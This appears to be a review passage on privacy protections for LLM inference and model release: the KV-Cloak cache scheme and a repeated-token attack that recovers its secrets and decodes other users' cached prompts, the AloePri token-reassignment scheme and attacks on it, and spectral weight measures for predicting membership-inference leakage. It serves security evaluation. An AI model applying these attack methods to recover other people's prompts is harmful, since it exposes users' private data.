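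A newer scheme called KV-Cloak combines shuffling with secret matrices to protect the KV cache, where a server stores vectors from earlier tokens to avoid recomputing them. Yi, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *When Shuffling Fails*, broke it by submitting a prompt that repeats one token. All the vectors in a block of the cache are then identical, so shuffling changes only the position of a secret marker that KV-Cloak adds to one vector. A block of 16 tokens has about 20 trillion possible orders, but this prompt produces only 16 different results, and the differences between them reveal the secret matrices.

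The attacker can then decode other users' blocks for as long as KV-Cloak keeps the same secrets. On 3,000 real prompts, the attack recovered every token in each block, but not their order. A language model then arranged the tokens into text close in meaning to the original. A cache operator who is also a customer could do all this without breaking the protocol. Changing the secrets between requests stops the attacker from reusing what it learned. Yi and colleagues recommend ordinary encryption instead, which is practical here because nobody has to compute on a stored cache.

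### A secret vocabulary

*Towards Privacy-Preserving LLM Inference via Covariant Obfuscation* (Lin, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) presents AloePri, a scheme that changes the model together with the prompt. The user secretly reassigns every token in the vocabulary, so that "fever" might become "window", then rearranges the model's embedding and output layers to match and sends the altered model to the server. The server receives a meaningless prompt and returns a meaningless answer, which the user translates back. This protects the answer as well as the prompt, but the user must already have the model's weights.

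A server could undo a simple reassignment by comparing the altered weights with the public ones. AloePri therefore adds noise to the embedding and output layers and multiplies the weights throughout the model by secret matrices that cancel out during the calculation. The server runs at normal speed on ordinary software. Lin and colleagues tested the scheme with the vocabulary-matching attack, which here tries to match altered weights to the originals:

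| Model | General knowledge (MMLU), original | MMLU with AloePri | Tokens recovered | Personal details recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 65.9% | 63.5% | 2.6% | 0% |
| Qwen3 14B | 87.6% | 84.6% | 25.1% | 1.6% |
| Qwen3 32B | 89.6% | 86.2% | 19.6% | 1.2% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1-Terminus (671B) | 91.7% | 90.7% | 4.8% | 1.1% |

The abstract's claim that attackers recover less than 5% of tokens refers to the DeepSeek model, but on Qwen3 14B they recovered a quarter. Halving the noise in the embeddings of another 14-billion-parameter model let the attack recover more than 30% of tokens, so the protection also depends on the amount of noise.

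The case for the shuffling schemes relied on counting permutations, but Lin and colleagues tested AloePri against attackers who know how it works. They also tried attacks based on token frequencies, a natural threat because AloePri reassigns tokens the same way in every prompt, as in a simple substitution cipher. When the attacker had other text from the same medical collection, the correct token was among its 100 best guesses 16.5% of the time. Lin and colleagues say AloePri is meant to protect against attackers with limited abilities, not against the worst case.

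A server that knows the plain text of even one prompt, such as a public document the user pastes in, can learn how every token in it was reassigned. The user could limit the damage by changing the secrets regularly, but would have to upload an altered model each time. Earlier attacks on disguised weights wouldn't work unchanged, because AloePri's matrices mix the rows that those attacks compare. Several schemes that disguise weights failed only when outsiders attacked them, so AloePri also needs outside testing before a hospital relies on it.

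### Checks before release

Some sensitive records never leave secure facilities known as trusted research environments. Researchers can train models there, but before taking a model out, they must show that it doesn't disclose information about individuals. The standard check is to attack the model. Facilities can do this with software such as SACRO-ML, which includes the LiRA attack, but training LiRA's reference models takes a lot of computation if a facility has to screen many models.

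Preen and Smith (2026), in *Predicting Privacy Leakage from Weight Spectral Density*, looked for signs of privacy leakage in the weights, an approach that would require no reference models or training data. One measure is the stable rank, the sum of a weight matrix's squared singular values divided by the largest of those squares. If the singular values are 3, 1 and 1, the stable rank is 11/9, or about 1.2, because one direction dominates. If all three are 2, the stable rank is 3. A high value means the matrix still resembles a random one, which the theory behind the measure associates with spare capacity for memorising examples.

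One study trained fully connected networks of various sizes on CIFAR-10 and on a table of 58,310 records, then attacked each network using LiRA with 64 reference models. LiRA's AUC was higher for networks with a higher stable rank. Another measure, which combines the size of the singular values with how quickly they fall off, better predicted the true positive rate at a false positive rate of 0.1%. Both measures predicted leakage better than the gap between training and test accuracy did, and combining them with that gap improved the predictions further.

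This could help a facility decide which models to audit first, but it isn't enough to clear a model for release. The networks were small and had no normalisation layers or dropout, so the relationship may differ in modern architectures. Like the ratio of losses, the measures describe the model as a whole and can miss a few patients whose data is badly exposed.

A full attack is useful even against a model with a formal guarantee, because it can expose mistakes in the software. If a developer claims ε = 1 per record but LiRA reaches a TPR of 2% at an FPR of 0.1%, with enough records to rule out chance, the claim is false.
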